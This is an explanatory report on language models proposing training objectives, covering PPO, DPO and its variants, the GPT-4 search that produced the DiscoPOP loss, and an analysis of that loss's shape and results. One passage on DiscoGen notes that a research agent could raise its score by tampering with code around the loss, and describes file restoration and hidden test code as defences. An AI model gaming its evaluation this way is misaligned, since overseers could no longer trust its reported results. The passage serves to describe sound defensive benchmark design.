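# Language models proposing reinforcement learning and preference optimization objectives

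## Training objectives and what it means to search for one

A training objective, or loss function, is a formula that turns a model's outputs on some data into one number. Training adjusts the model to lower that number, so the formula largely determines what the model gets better at. People have usually written these formulas by hand, starting from a theory or a hunch and testing the result. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, GPT-4, to write them instead. GPT-4 wrote a loss function as a short piece of Python, and the researchers trained a chat model with it, reported the chat model's test score back to GPT-4 and asked for another. Other groups have since run the same kind of search on simulated robots, games and reasoning models.

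The objectives a search like this can find depend on how much freedom the formulas leave, which is easiest to see in formulas that people designed.

### Loss and gradient

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0, the loss is 9 and its slope, called the gradient, is 2(w − 3) = −6. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient from w moves w to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Repeating this step, a procedure called gradient descent, brings w closer to 3. Training a language model works the same way, but with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fresh sample of data at each step.

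Training adjusts a model using only the slope of the loss. Adding 100 to the loss changes nothing, because the slope at every point stays the same. Where the loss is flat, the model learns nothing from it, and designers sometimes make parts of a loss flat on purpose.

### Two objectives for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of a list of right answers. In a state s, it picks an action a and receives a reward from its environment, such as points in a game. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.81. The agent's standard goal is to maximize the expected discounted return, as in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning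 Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

That goal does not work directly as a loss. The return comes from a game emulator or a physics simulator, sometimes thousands of steps after the action that led to it, and the learner generally has no differentiable formula for the environment. So researchers write substitute formulas whose gradients should increase the return, and many such formulas are possible.

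One family learns to predict returns. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate Q from the pixels of Atari games, using the temporal-difference loss:

L = (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

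Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The first two terms form the target. The network's estimate should agree with this target, which is an estimate made one step later and includes one more real reward. Suppose the network estimates Q(s, a) as 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is also 2, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 2.8, the error 0.8 and the loss 0.64, and a gradient step raises the estimate towards 2.8.

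The target contains the network's own output, so it changes as the network trains. Mnih and colleagues therefore computed the target with parameters from the previous iteration and kept those fixed during the update. Later versions use a frozen copy of the network and refresh it only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every gradient step, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

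Another family adjusts the policy directly. It relies on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In this formula Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a and then carries on with its current policy, not with the best possible play, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that same policy from state s onwards. A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the policy does on average in that state, and the natural response is to make the action more probable. The difficulty is how far to go, since the agent gathered its data under the old policy and a large change makes those data a poor guide. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, answered with a clipped objective, now universally called PPO. Write q for the ratio π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), the action's new probability over its old one. PPO maximizes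 the average of

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

and the loss is the negative of that. The clip function cuts q off at the edges of a narrow band, from 0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2. If the advantage is 1 and q has reached 1.5, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2 and stays there however much further q rises, so the gradient vanishes and the update has nothing more to gain. If the advantage is −1 and q is 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped −1.5. The slope survives, and training pulls the probability of the bad action back down.

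Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without the clip, the average score was −0.39, negative because training went badly wrong on one robot. With the clip and ε = 0.2, it was 0.82. The best of several alternatives that replaced the clip with a penalty on policy change scored 0.74. Changing a few characters of the formula took the method from worse than random to the best score in the comparison, which is a fair argument for searching over formulas. But raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the score to 0.70, a bigger loss than switching to the best penalty. The constants in an objective can matter as much as its form, so a comparison of forms has to account for the choice of constants.

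The same formula is used to train language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the clipped objective, and GRPO, a relative of PPO common in training reasoning models, also keeps the clip.

### From preferences to a loss

Much of what people want from a chatbot has no score attached. It is easier to show someone two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. The result is a preference pair, with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt x. The established way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to them and then trains the policy against that model, usually with PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed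 that one loss can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that the two-stage procedure already had, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge, so the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

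This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer whose reward is higher by β becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too many to go through, and that had made the solution hard to use in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by turning the equation inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

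r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now bring in the people who did the choosing. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that someone prefers y_w to y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference

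ρ = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

In words, ρ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. To fit the policy to the recorded preferences, one makes them as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(βρ). Written out, that is the DPO loss:

log(1 + exp(−βρ))

Training no longer requires a reward model or text generation. The objective also no longer has a separate term to penalize drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty works through the reference model inside ρ.

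For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected answer is more likely. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the two answers −35 and −43. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so ρ is 10. With β at 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues used in their search, βρ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. With β at 0.5, the same policy would have a loss of 0.007, and moving further from the reference could barely reduce it. This is how a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so if the two log-probabilities had instead fallen to −45 and −53, ρ would still be 10, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely than it was at the start.

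The slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ is −β · σ(−βρ). A pair the policy still ranks badly gets nearly the full weight β, and a pair it ranks well gets almost none. Here too, the exact shape of the loss mattered in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### Other curves in place of the logistic

The last step does not have to use the logistic function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that telling the chosen answer from the rejected one is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have many losses. It wrote the general form as f(βρ), where f takes one number and returns one number, and the choice of f determines the method. The table also gives the value of each loss for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly (βρ = −1), the pair worked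 out above (0.5) and a pair that the policy already ranks well (3).

| Function | f(βρ) | Preference method | βρ = −1 | βρ = 0.5 | βρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | DPO | 1.313 | 0.474 | 0.049 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | SLiC | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | IPO | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | none at the time | 2.718 | 0.607 | 0.050 |

The losses differ in the right-hand column. At βρ = 3, the logistic loss is small, but it keeps falling as βρ increases. The hinge loss is flat from βρ = 1 onwards, so a pair that has cleared the margin no longer affects training. The squared loss rises after βρ = 1, which pulls an overconfident policy back.

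Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed the squared loss, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, to fix a problem the logistic loss has with one-sided data. If a reference model gives two possible answers a probability of one half each, and raters always prefer the first, the DPO loss keeps falling as ρ grows. Its optimum therefore gives the first answer a probability of 1, whatever the value of β. The squared loss has its minimum at ρ = 1/β, which gives the first answer a probability of 62 per cent when β is 2 and 99 per cent when β is 0.2, so β again controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model. (The paper's constant τ is half of β in this notation.) One-sided data are common, since most datasets record a single verdict on each pair. However, the paper's experiments used only three or four possible answers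 and no language model.

The table's hinge row also simplifies the history, because its f(βρ) form is Tang and colleagues' tidied version of the loss used in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The original loss compares the policy's own log-probabilities for the two answers, without a reference model. A separate term keeps the policy near its starting point by rewarding it for giving high probability to a target text.

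With the problem in this form, one can search for f. It fits on a line of code, and theory does little to narrow the choice. Tang and colleagues require f to have a negative slope at zero, and they proved that the best policy under any such loss is also the best KL-penalized policy for a reward model fitted with the same f. This guarantee holds for every curve in the table, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

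It is less clear how much searching over f can improve performance. Tang and colleagues compared several choices of f, including on a summarization task with a language model, and found that all performed similarly once they had tuned β for each. If that holds widely, a search that scores every candidate at one fixed β, as Lu and colleagues' did, may partly be finding choices of f that happen to suit that β. Performance also depends on more than f. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) reports that iterative versions of DPO generally beat the one-pass version, and attributes much of the advantage to their separate preference model, which changes the training signal rather than f.

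### Objective, reward and optimizer

An objective is easily confused with a reward function or an optimizer. A reward function specifies what counts as success in a particular task. An optimizer turns gradients into parameter changes. In the example with w, its rule was "subtract 0.1 times the gradient", but in practice it is usually something more elaborate, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. The objective comes between the two and supplies the gradients that the optimizer uses.

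In the Atari work, the reward was the change in game score, the objective was the temporal-difference loss, and the optimizer was RMSProp. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that a single step size would suit all the games. This changed the reward but not the formula for the loss, and it meant the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

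Researchers have used machine search to find reward functions, objectives and optimizers. Language models were already writing reward functions in 2023, but Lu and colleagues observe that these were specific to one environment, whereas a loss such as f(βρ) can be used with any set of preference pairs. Goldie and colleagues searched separately for a component of the PPO objective and for optimizers. The line between reward and objective is not perfectly sharp. In feedback training with PPO, for example, engineers commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while in DPO the same penalty is part of the loss.

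### Two loops and a score

A search for an objective has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model by ordinary gradient descent on one candidate, a proposed objective written as runnable code. The outer loop chooses the next candidate based on how well the trained models performed. Lu and colleagues define the goal as finding the objective f that maximizes η, the model's performance after training with f. This report calls η the candidate's fitness. In their work, η was the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades.

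A search has to measure a candidate's fitness with something other than the candidate's own loss, because loss values from different formulas are not comparable. Dividing a formula by ten, for example, makes its loss ten times smaller. In the table, the worked pair has a squared loss of 0.25 and an exponential loss of 0.607, but we can't tell from these values which loss trains the better model.

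The outer loop also has no gradient to use when the objective is program text, so a person or a program must propose each new version, do a full training run with it and compare scores. When the objective is itself a neural network, researchers can sometimes improve it by differentiating through the whole training run. Each candidate in Lu and colleagues' search took four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model, and had to return one number. This space is wider than f(βρ) because a candidate could combine the four in other ways, and the search tested about a hundred candidates.

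Picking the best of a hundred noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky as well as those that were good. The usual protection is to test the winner on a held-out task, one whose scores played no part in the search or in choosing the winner. Goldie and colleagues, for instance, searched on a simulated four-legged robot and then tested the results on other robots and on games. The condition about choosing the winner is easy to violate. Lu and colleagues chose the DiscoPOP loss, a blend of the logistic and exponential curves, partly because it did consistently well on tasks outside the search, so those tasks no longer count as held out for DiscoPOP.

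## How the loop of proposing, training and scoring works

Lu and colleagues ran their search as a conversation in which GPT-4 proposed new candidates and a program tested and scored them. Once the search was running, no expert had to step in between candidates.

### The prompt and the reply

Lu and colleagues began the conversation with a system prompt, an instruction that applies to everything after it. They gave GPT-4 the role of a machine learning researcher who is trying out loss functions. They told it that it was "deeply familiar with binary classification losses from the literature" and asked it to be creative and to refer to earlier work where possible.

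The rest of the prompt required every candidate to be a Python function that takes the same four log-probabilities. GPT-4 could add its own constants inside the function, but β stayed at 0.05. The prompt included an instruction to maximize the candidates' fitness but did not name the task used to score them, so GPT-4 could not tailor a loss to MT-Bench.

The first message after the system prompt contains code for four published losses, each with its MT-Bench score. Starting a search from known, working objectives like these is called a warm start. The logistic loss used in DPO scored 7.8875, the hinge loss 7.88125 and the squared loss 7.84. A paired version of KTO, a loss based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses, scored 7.603125. An MT-Bench score averages 160 grades, two for each of 80 questions, so the gap between the logistic and hinge losses equals one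 point on a single grade.

GPT-4 replied in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. The "thought" field held its reasoning about what to try next, the "name" field held a name for the new loss, and the "code" field held the loss function. Language models write text in order, so GPT-4 had already written its reasoning when it began the code. The example reply in the system prompt was DPO, so GPT-4 saw the DPO code twice before it proposed anything.

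### Testing, training and scoring

Before using GPU time, the program runs unit tests, which are quick automatic checks, on the new function. One test checks that the function returns a separate loss for each preference pair rather than a single average for the whole batch. If the function fails a test, the program sends GPT-4 the error message and asks for another function.

A candidate that passes replaces the DPO loss in an existing training recipe, and the rest of the recipe stays the same. Each run starts from the same copy of Gemma 7B, an open Google model already fine-tuned on example conversations. The run goes twice through a dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs, using 128 pairs per update, for roughly 100 updates. The trained model then answers the MT-Bench questions, and the program sends the model's average grade back to the proposer with a request for the next loss.

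GPT-4 receives only that average from the run, with no learning curve or breakdown by type of question. The conversation also contains every earlier loss with its score or error message. The search ends after a fixed number of candidates or when the results settle.

One training run took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours. Training about 100 candidates adds up to some 400 GPU-hours, or about two days on a single eight-GPU machine. This excludes generating and grading the answers. The total is modest partly because each candidate had only one run, and three runs each would have taken 1,200 GPU-hours.

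### One search from start to finish

Lu and colleagues published the log of one complete search, and the table lists its 18 proposals in order. The baseline was DPO's score of 7.8875.

| No. | Candidate | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic loss with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ | 7.709 |
| 2 | Logistic loss with a margin that depends on the policy's confidence | 7.519 |
| 3 | Logistic loss plus hinge loss | 7.738 |
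| 4 | The same sum, with weights of 2 and 0.5 | 7.856 |
| 5 | Blend that moves from logistic to hinge as ρ rises | 7.669 |
| 6 | Logistic loss, squared | 7.601 |
| 7 | Logistic loss with less weight on pairs with a high ρ | 7.841 |
| 8 | Logistic loss with ρ divided by 2 | 7.869 |
| 9 | Logistic loss with label smoothing | failed the tests |
| 10 | Label smoothing, rewritten | 6.425 |
| 11 | Logistic loss weighted by a pair's position in the batch | 7.872 |
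| 12 | Logistic loss with half weight on pairs with a negative ρ | 7.941 |
| 13 | No. 12 with a margin of 0.2 | 7.613 |
| 14 | Triplet loss, an idea from embedding learning | failed the tests |
| 15 | Triplet loss, rewritten | failed the tests |
| 16 | Separate logistic terms for the two answers, with margins | failed the tests |
| 17 | The same idea, rewritten | 7.525 |
| 18 | Logistic loss scaled by the policy's distance from the reference | 7.331 |

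In one search, four candidates failed the tests and 14 went on to training, where only No. 12 beat DPO. Most proposals in that search were small changes to the logistic loss or mixtures of it with the hinge loss. A second search tried a smoothed hinge loss and an exponential loss, then blends of several curves. Lu and colleagues plotted fewer than 20 candidates for each search, so the hundred or so candidates overall probably came from several separate conversations.

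Some of the candidates are hardly new losses. No. 8 divides ρ by 2, which is the same as running DPO with β at 0.025 instead of 0.05, so that run only tested a different constant. No. 1 is even closer to DPO. With β at 0.05, its margin of 0.1 shifts βρ by 0.005, which changes the slope of the loss by at most half a per cent. Training with this loss should be practically the same as training with DPO, yet its fitness was 0.18 lower. Nearly all of that gap must be due to chance in the training run or the grading. No. 12 scored only 0.05 higher than DPO, so a single run is weak evidence that it is the better loss. Nos. 12 and 13 are also very similar, but their fitness differed by 0.33.

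Another weakness is that the unit tests could check the shape of a function's output but not whether the function implemented the intended loss. Nos. 9 and 10 were attempts at label smoothing, which trains a model towards, say, 90 per cent confidence in the recorded label instead of 100. No. 9 had the right idea but returned one average for the batch, so the tests rejected it. When GPT-4 rewrote the function as No. 10, it fixed the shape but dropped a minus sign. The new loss is lowest where σ(βρ) is 0.45, so it trains the policy to favour the rejected answer slightly more than the reference model does. No. 10 passed the tests, but the trained model got the worst score in the log. In its next "thought", GPT-4 attributed the result to label smoothing, and it did not try the idea again in that search.

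### The same loop on image classification

Lu and colleagues also tried the loop on a problem that needs less compute: classifying images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each candidate, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for 5 epochs, or passes through the data. They then gave GPT-4 the network's accuracy on validation images, which were kept out of training. The search covered about 30 proposals.

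The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. GPT-4 first proposed cross-entropy with label smoothing and adjusted its settings. It then tried a squared-error loss, which penalizes the squared difference between the output and the target, and accuracy rose. When it combined the two losses, accuracy rose again. Lu and colleagues read this as evidence that the method does more than sample known losses at random, because it combined separate ideas. That describes the sequence fairly, but both losses are standard and the account covers a single search.

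They then used the three best losses to train three networks, the ResNet-18, a SimpleDLA and an EfficientNetB0, for 100 epochs. All three losses beat plain cross-entropy. The longer runs were a useful check because a loss that only speeds up the first 5 epochs might lose its advantage later. But the images were the same as in the search, so the test doesn't show whether the losses work on other data. Plain cross-entropy is also a weak baseline, because label smoothing was already a well-known improvement on it.

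### What happens without feedback, or with a different context

Training on CIFAR-10 took little enough compute to allow experiments on the loop itself. In one experiment, GPT-4 kept proposing losses but received no fitness values. The results were worse, with fewer improvements along the way, and Lu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not refine its ideas without scores. This is their most direct evidence that the loop adds something to GPT-4's prior knowledge, but they do not say how many runs it is based on.

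In the other comparisons, Lu and colleagues averaged each setting over only three independent runs, so they could have detected only large effects. They tried sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which control how randomly GPT-4 chooses words. They also varied the history in GPT-4's prompt, including either everything in chronological order or only the best losses so far, sorted by score or unsorted. In other runs they left out the "thought" texts, or the failed code with its error messages. None of these changes made much difference. They did not repeat the experiment on preference losses, where scores are noisier and each candidate takes far more compute to test.

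The choice of language model may not have been critical. Sakana AI, the company where two of the researchers worked, reported that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable loss functions, and that the team chose GPT-4 to see what a leading model could do.

### Other ways to build the loop

Later systems keep the cycle of proposing, training and scoring. They differ mainly in what they show the proposer before it writes and how much of the training code it may change.

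In a running conversation, the proposer sees everything that has happened so far, in order. This is simple, but the text gets longer with each candidate, and the latest result tends to set the direction of the next step, as it did in the log above. With an evolving population, the outer loop instead picks parents from a pool of candidates, usually by fitness, and the proposer rewrites one parent or combines two. It typically sees the code and scores of those parents and little of what failed elsewhere. Sakana AI also described the 2024 search in evolutionary terms, calling the language model a "code-level mutation operator", although GPT-4 saw the whole history.

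*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of evolutionary search to complete update rules, meaning all the code that turns an agent's experience into a training step. The policy network, optimizer and training settings stay fixed. The paper argues that the parts of reinforcement learning code depend on each other so closely that the loss is hard to replace on its own, so it searches over the whole update rule. It uses a language model to make the edits because random edits to such code would seldom leave a working program.

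A third design adds written lessons to the stored results. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system called POISE to search for better ways to train reasoning models. After each run, a language model studies the training curves and test scores and writes a reflection on why the change helped or hurt. POISE archives the reflection with the proposal, the code and the results. For the next round, it selects an earlier proposal, called the parent, to build on. The proposer sees the parent and its reflection, some of the strongest entries in the archive, some entries that differ from the parent in structure or ancestry, and ideas from published papers. The proposer then drafts several proposals, and POISE implements only the most promising one.

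This gives the proposer far more information than one number per candidate, but a mistaken reflection can skew every proposal that builds on it. Xia and colleagues treat the reflections as hypotheses about what caused a gain. POISE also checks whether the code matches the written proposal before the full training run, and allows a limited number of corrections. A check like this might have caught the missing minus sign in No. 10. The main search covered 64 algorithms, including the starting one, and used eight A100s for each run, so it was similar in scale to the 2024 search.

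The proposer can also be an agent, a language model that opens files, edits them and runs programs on its own. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, which generates research tasks for such agents. In one example, the agent has to write the loss and the network for a reinforcement learning system. It can read the rest of the codebase and start training runs on two environments, a simulated robot called Ant and the Atari game Freeway. When the agent has finished, DiscoGen tests its loss and network on two other environments, Pusher and Craftax.

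An agent with this much access could raise its score by tampering with the code around the loss. Before the final test, DiscoGen restores every file the agent was not supposed to change. It also creates the test code only after the search ends, so the agent never sees which environments the test includes. This separates search from testing more strictly than the 2024 search did, which used results on tasks outside the search to help choose the loss that became DiscoPOP.

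DiscoGen can start the agent with either a working baseline or an empty function. Goldie, Wang and colleagues argue that full implementations can narrow what agents try, and point to an earlier benchmark on which agents fell back on tuning constants. Several candidates in the 2024 log, which began from DPO, likewise tuned constants. However, starting from an empty function makes some tasks too hard for the agent to make any progress.

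*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives its agents the most freedom. They receive a base model and may write any code, collect training data and choose any training method, but they may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or fine-tune a different model. One agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, brought the small model Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on a test of function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's own tuned version. That gain could come from the data as easily as from the objective. The narrow format that Lu and colleagues used rules out most such gains, but it makes clear that any real difference between two candidates comes from the loss.

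It is still uncertain how much the more elaborate designs help. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues took nine problems from the paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, and sampled programs from a language model at random. This matched AlphaEvolve on two of the nine, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, on eight. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who set up each problem in a form that is easy to search. None of the nine was a search for a training objective, and on CIFAR-10 the scores did seem to help GPT-4. But Lu and colleagues also did a lot of this setup when they reduced preference training to one short function of four numbers. A fair test of their loop would compare it with using the same 400 GPU-hours on losses that GPT-4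 wrote without seeing any scores.

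## The DiscoPOP loss: formula, behaviour and results

From roughly a hundred candidates, Lu and colleagues singled out one that blends two known curves, the logistic and the exponential. GPT-4 had named it the log-ratio modulated loss. They renamed it DiscoPOP, short for Discovered Preference Optimization. Writing x for βρ, the formula is

(1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · exp(−x)

with the constant τ at 0.05. The function σ, which turned a reward difference into a probability in the derivation of DPO, here sets the mix. For a pair that the policy ranks badly, σ(x/τ) is close to 0 and the loss is almost purely logistic, the same as DPO. For a pair that it ranks well, σ(x/τ) is close to 1 and the exponential curve takes over. A small τ makes the changeover abrupt. With β at 0.05, the share of the exponential curve rises from 5 to 95 per cent between ρ = −3 and ρ = 3.

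Two versions of the formula printed in the paper contain a sign error. The version above matches GPT-4's code.

### Why the formula contains τ

GPT-4's code has no τ and computes the mixing weight as σ(ρ), while the two curves use βρ. The search could not expose this inconsistency because every run used β = 0.05. At another value of β, the curves stretch or shrink but the changeover between them stays where it was, so the loss changes shape. Lu and colleagues feared that this could stop models from converging, so they replaced σ(ρ) with σ(βρ/τ). Four other losses among their best needed a similar fix.

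At β = 0.05 the multiplication by β and the division by τ cancel, so the repaired loss is exactly the one GPT-4 proposed. The chat and summarization results all come from runs at that value and therefore apply to both versions. At any other β the two losses differ, and the researchers used the repaired one when they varied β.

### A trough where training starts

The formula is easier to understand as DPO plus an extra term:

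log(1 + exp(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · [ exp(−x) − log(1 + exp(−x)) ]

The bracket is always positive, so the DiscoPOP loss is above the DPO loss everywhere. For well-ranked pairs, the bracket approaches zero because log(1 + u) is nearly equal to u when u is small. For badly ranked pairs, the bracket grows, but the weight in front of it shrinks much faster, roughly as exp(20x). The extra term therefore approaches zero at both extremes and peaks in between, at about 0.23 near ρ = 2.5 when β = 0.05.

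The table compares the two losses at that β, with slopes per unit of ρ. Gradient descent raises ρ where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive.

| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 | −0.026 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 | −0.025 | +0.039 |
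| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 | −0.024 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 | −0.022 | −0.037 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 | −0.019 | −0.030 |
| 60 | 0.049 | 0.050 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The DPO loss always decreases as ρ increases. The DiscoPOP loss falls to a local minimum at ρ = −2.37, rises to a local maximum at ρ = 1.44, and then decreases from there on. It is therefore non-convex, unlike the four standard losses, because a convex curve cannot rise and then fall. The paper gives the same two positions but labels them as values of βρ. The loss values it reports for them, 0.786 and 0.878, fit only if the positions are values of ρ at β = 0.05. The corresponding values of βρ are −0.119 and 0.072.

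Every pair begins between the two, at ρ = 0, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The slope at that point therefore decides the direction of the first update. At β = 0.05 it has three parts:

- The DPO loss contributes −0.025.
- The gap between the exponential and logistic curves narrows as ρ grows. At half weight, this contributes −0.0125.
- The mix moves towards the exponential curve by a quarter for each unit of ρ. The exponential curve stands at 1 and the logistic at 0.693, so this contributes 0.25 × 0.307, or +0.077.

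The sum is +0.039, so the loss rises here as ρ grows. Both curves fall, but the loss is shifting from the lower curve to the higher one, and this shift raises it faster than either curve falls.

On the first batch, the DiscoPOP gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the DPO gradient and is about 1.6 times as large, so the first update teaches the policy to favour the rejected answers. This result is calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run, but GPT-4's published code gives the same numbers at β = 0.05. Lu and colleagues noticed something unusual here and wrote that the loss has "negative gradients at the starting point". However, the slope of the loss at ρ = 0 is positive, and a negative slope there would be normal, as it is for DPO. Their phrase makes sense only if it refers to the direction of the update, which is reversed.

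The initial slope of the repaired loss is β · (0.077/τ − 0.75). It is negative, as in DPO, when τ exceeds about 0.10, and at τ = 0.12 the trough is gone. Below about 0.10, the slope is positive at every β, because β does not affect its sign. GPT-4's original version has a positive initial slope only when β is below about 0.10. The repair kept the shape of the loss the same at every β, as its designers wanted, but it also made the initial slope positive at settings where the original code would have had a negative one.

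### How a model can still learn from it

If a training run contained a single pair and took small enough steps, the pair would move from ρ = 0 into the trough and stay there. Real runs contain thousands of pairs that share the same parameters, so an update computed on one batch also shifts ρ for every other pair, some up and some down. This can carry a pair over the bump, since the loss rises only from 0.847 at ρ = 0 to 0.878 at the top.

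Past the bump, the loss has a steeper gradient than DPO. The slope of the exponential curve is 1 + exp(−x) times that of the logistic, so the gradient is nearly double DPO's at first and approaches it as x grows. A pair at ρ = 5, which the policy already ranks correctly, gets about as large a gradient as one at ρ = −20. Compared with DPO, the added emphasis falls on small positive differences, although the paper describes the exponential part as emphasizing larger differences more strongly.

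Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd shape might introduce a curriculum, in which the model learns some pairs before others, or a useful element of randomness, but they did not test either idea. In their chat runs, the policy trained with DiscoPOP ranked evaluation pairs correctly less often than those trained with the other three losses in the comparison, which included DPO. This is consistent with pairs resting in the trough, where ρ is slightly negative and they would count as errors. The researchers took this as a sign that ranking accuracy is a weak indicator of the quality of a model's answers.

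Training with τ at 0.12, which keeps the blend but removes the trough, would be a simple way to test whether the trough helps, harms or makes no difference. The closest comparison in the paper is another of GPT-4's losses, a fixed equal mix of the same two curves. It has no trough and did worse than DPO on the main chat test outside the search, but its slope also differs from DiscoPOP's outside the trough, and the result comes from one trained model.

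### Results on chat and summarization

That chat test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which the trained model answers about 800 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from another model. Here, the other model was either GPT-4 or the model before preference training. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo prefers the trained model's answer. A length-controlled version corrects statistically for its bias toward long answers.

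For summarization, the researchers trained the same starting model on about 8,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 694 posts with human-preferred summaries and with the starting model's. The table gives win rates in per cent with standard errors, except for the length-controlled TL;DR scores, whose errors the paper rounds to zero.

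| Test and opponent | DPO | Official DPO model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 13.21 ± 1.02 |
| same, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
| AlpacaEval, starting model | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 79.27 ± 1.24 |
| same, length-controlled | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| TL;DR, human choice | 88.27 ± 1.07 | – | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
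| same, length-controlled | 82.82 | – | 81.88 |
| TL;DR, starting model | 54.38 ± 1.52 | – | 53.46 ± 1.52 |
| same, length-controlled | 54.64 | – | 55.10 |

Lu and colleagues lead with the first row, a rise from 11.23 to 13.21 per cent. If the two errors are independent, the 1.98-point gap has a standard error of 1.4, so chance could easily produce it. Both models answered the same instructions, so comparing them instruction by instruction might be more sensitive, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

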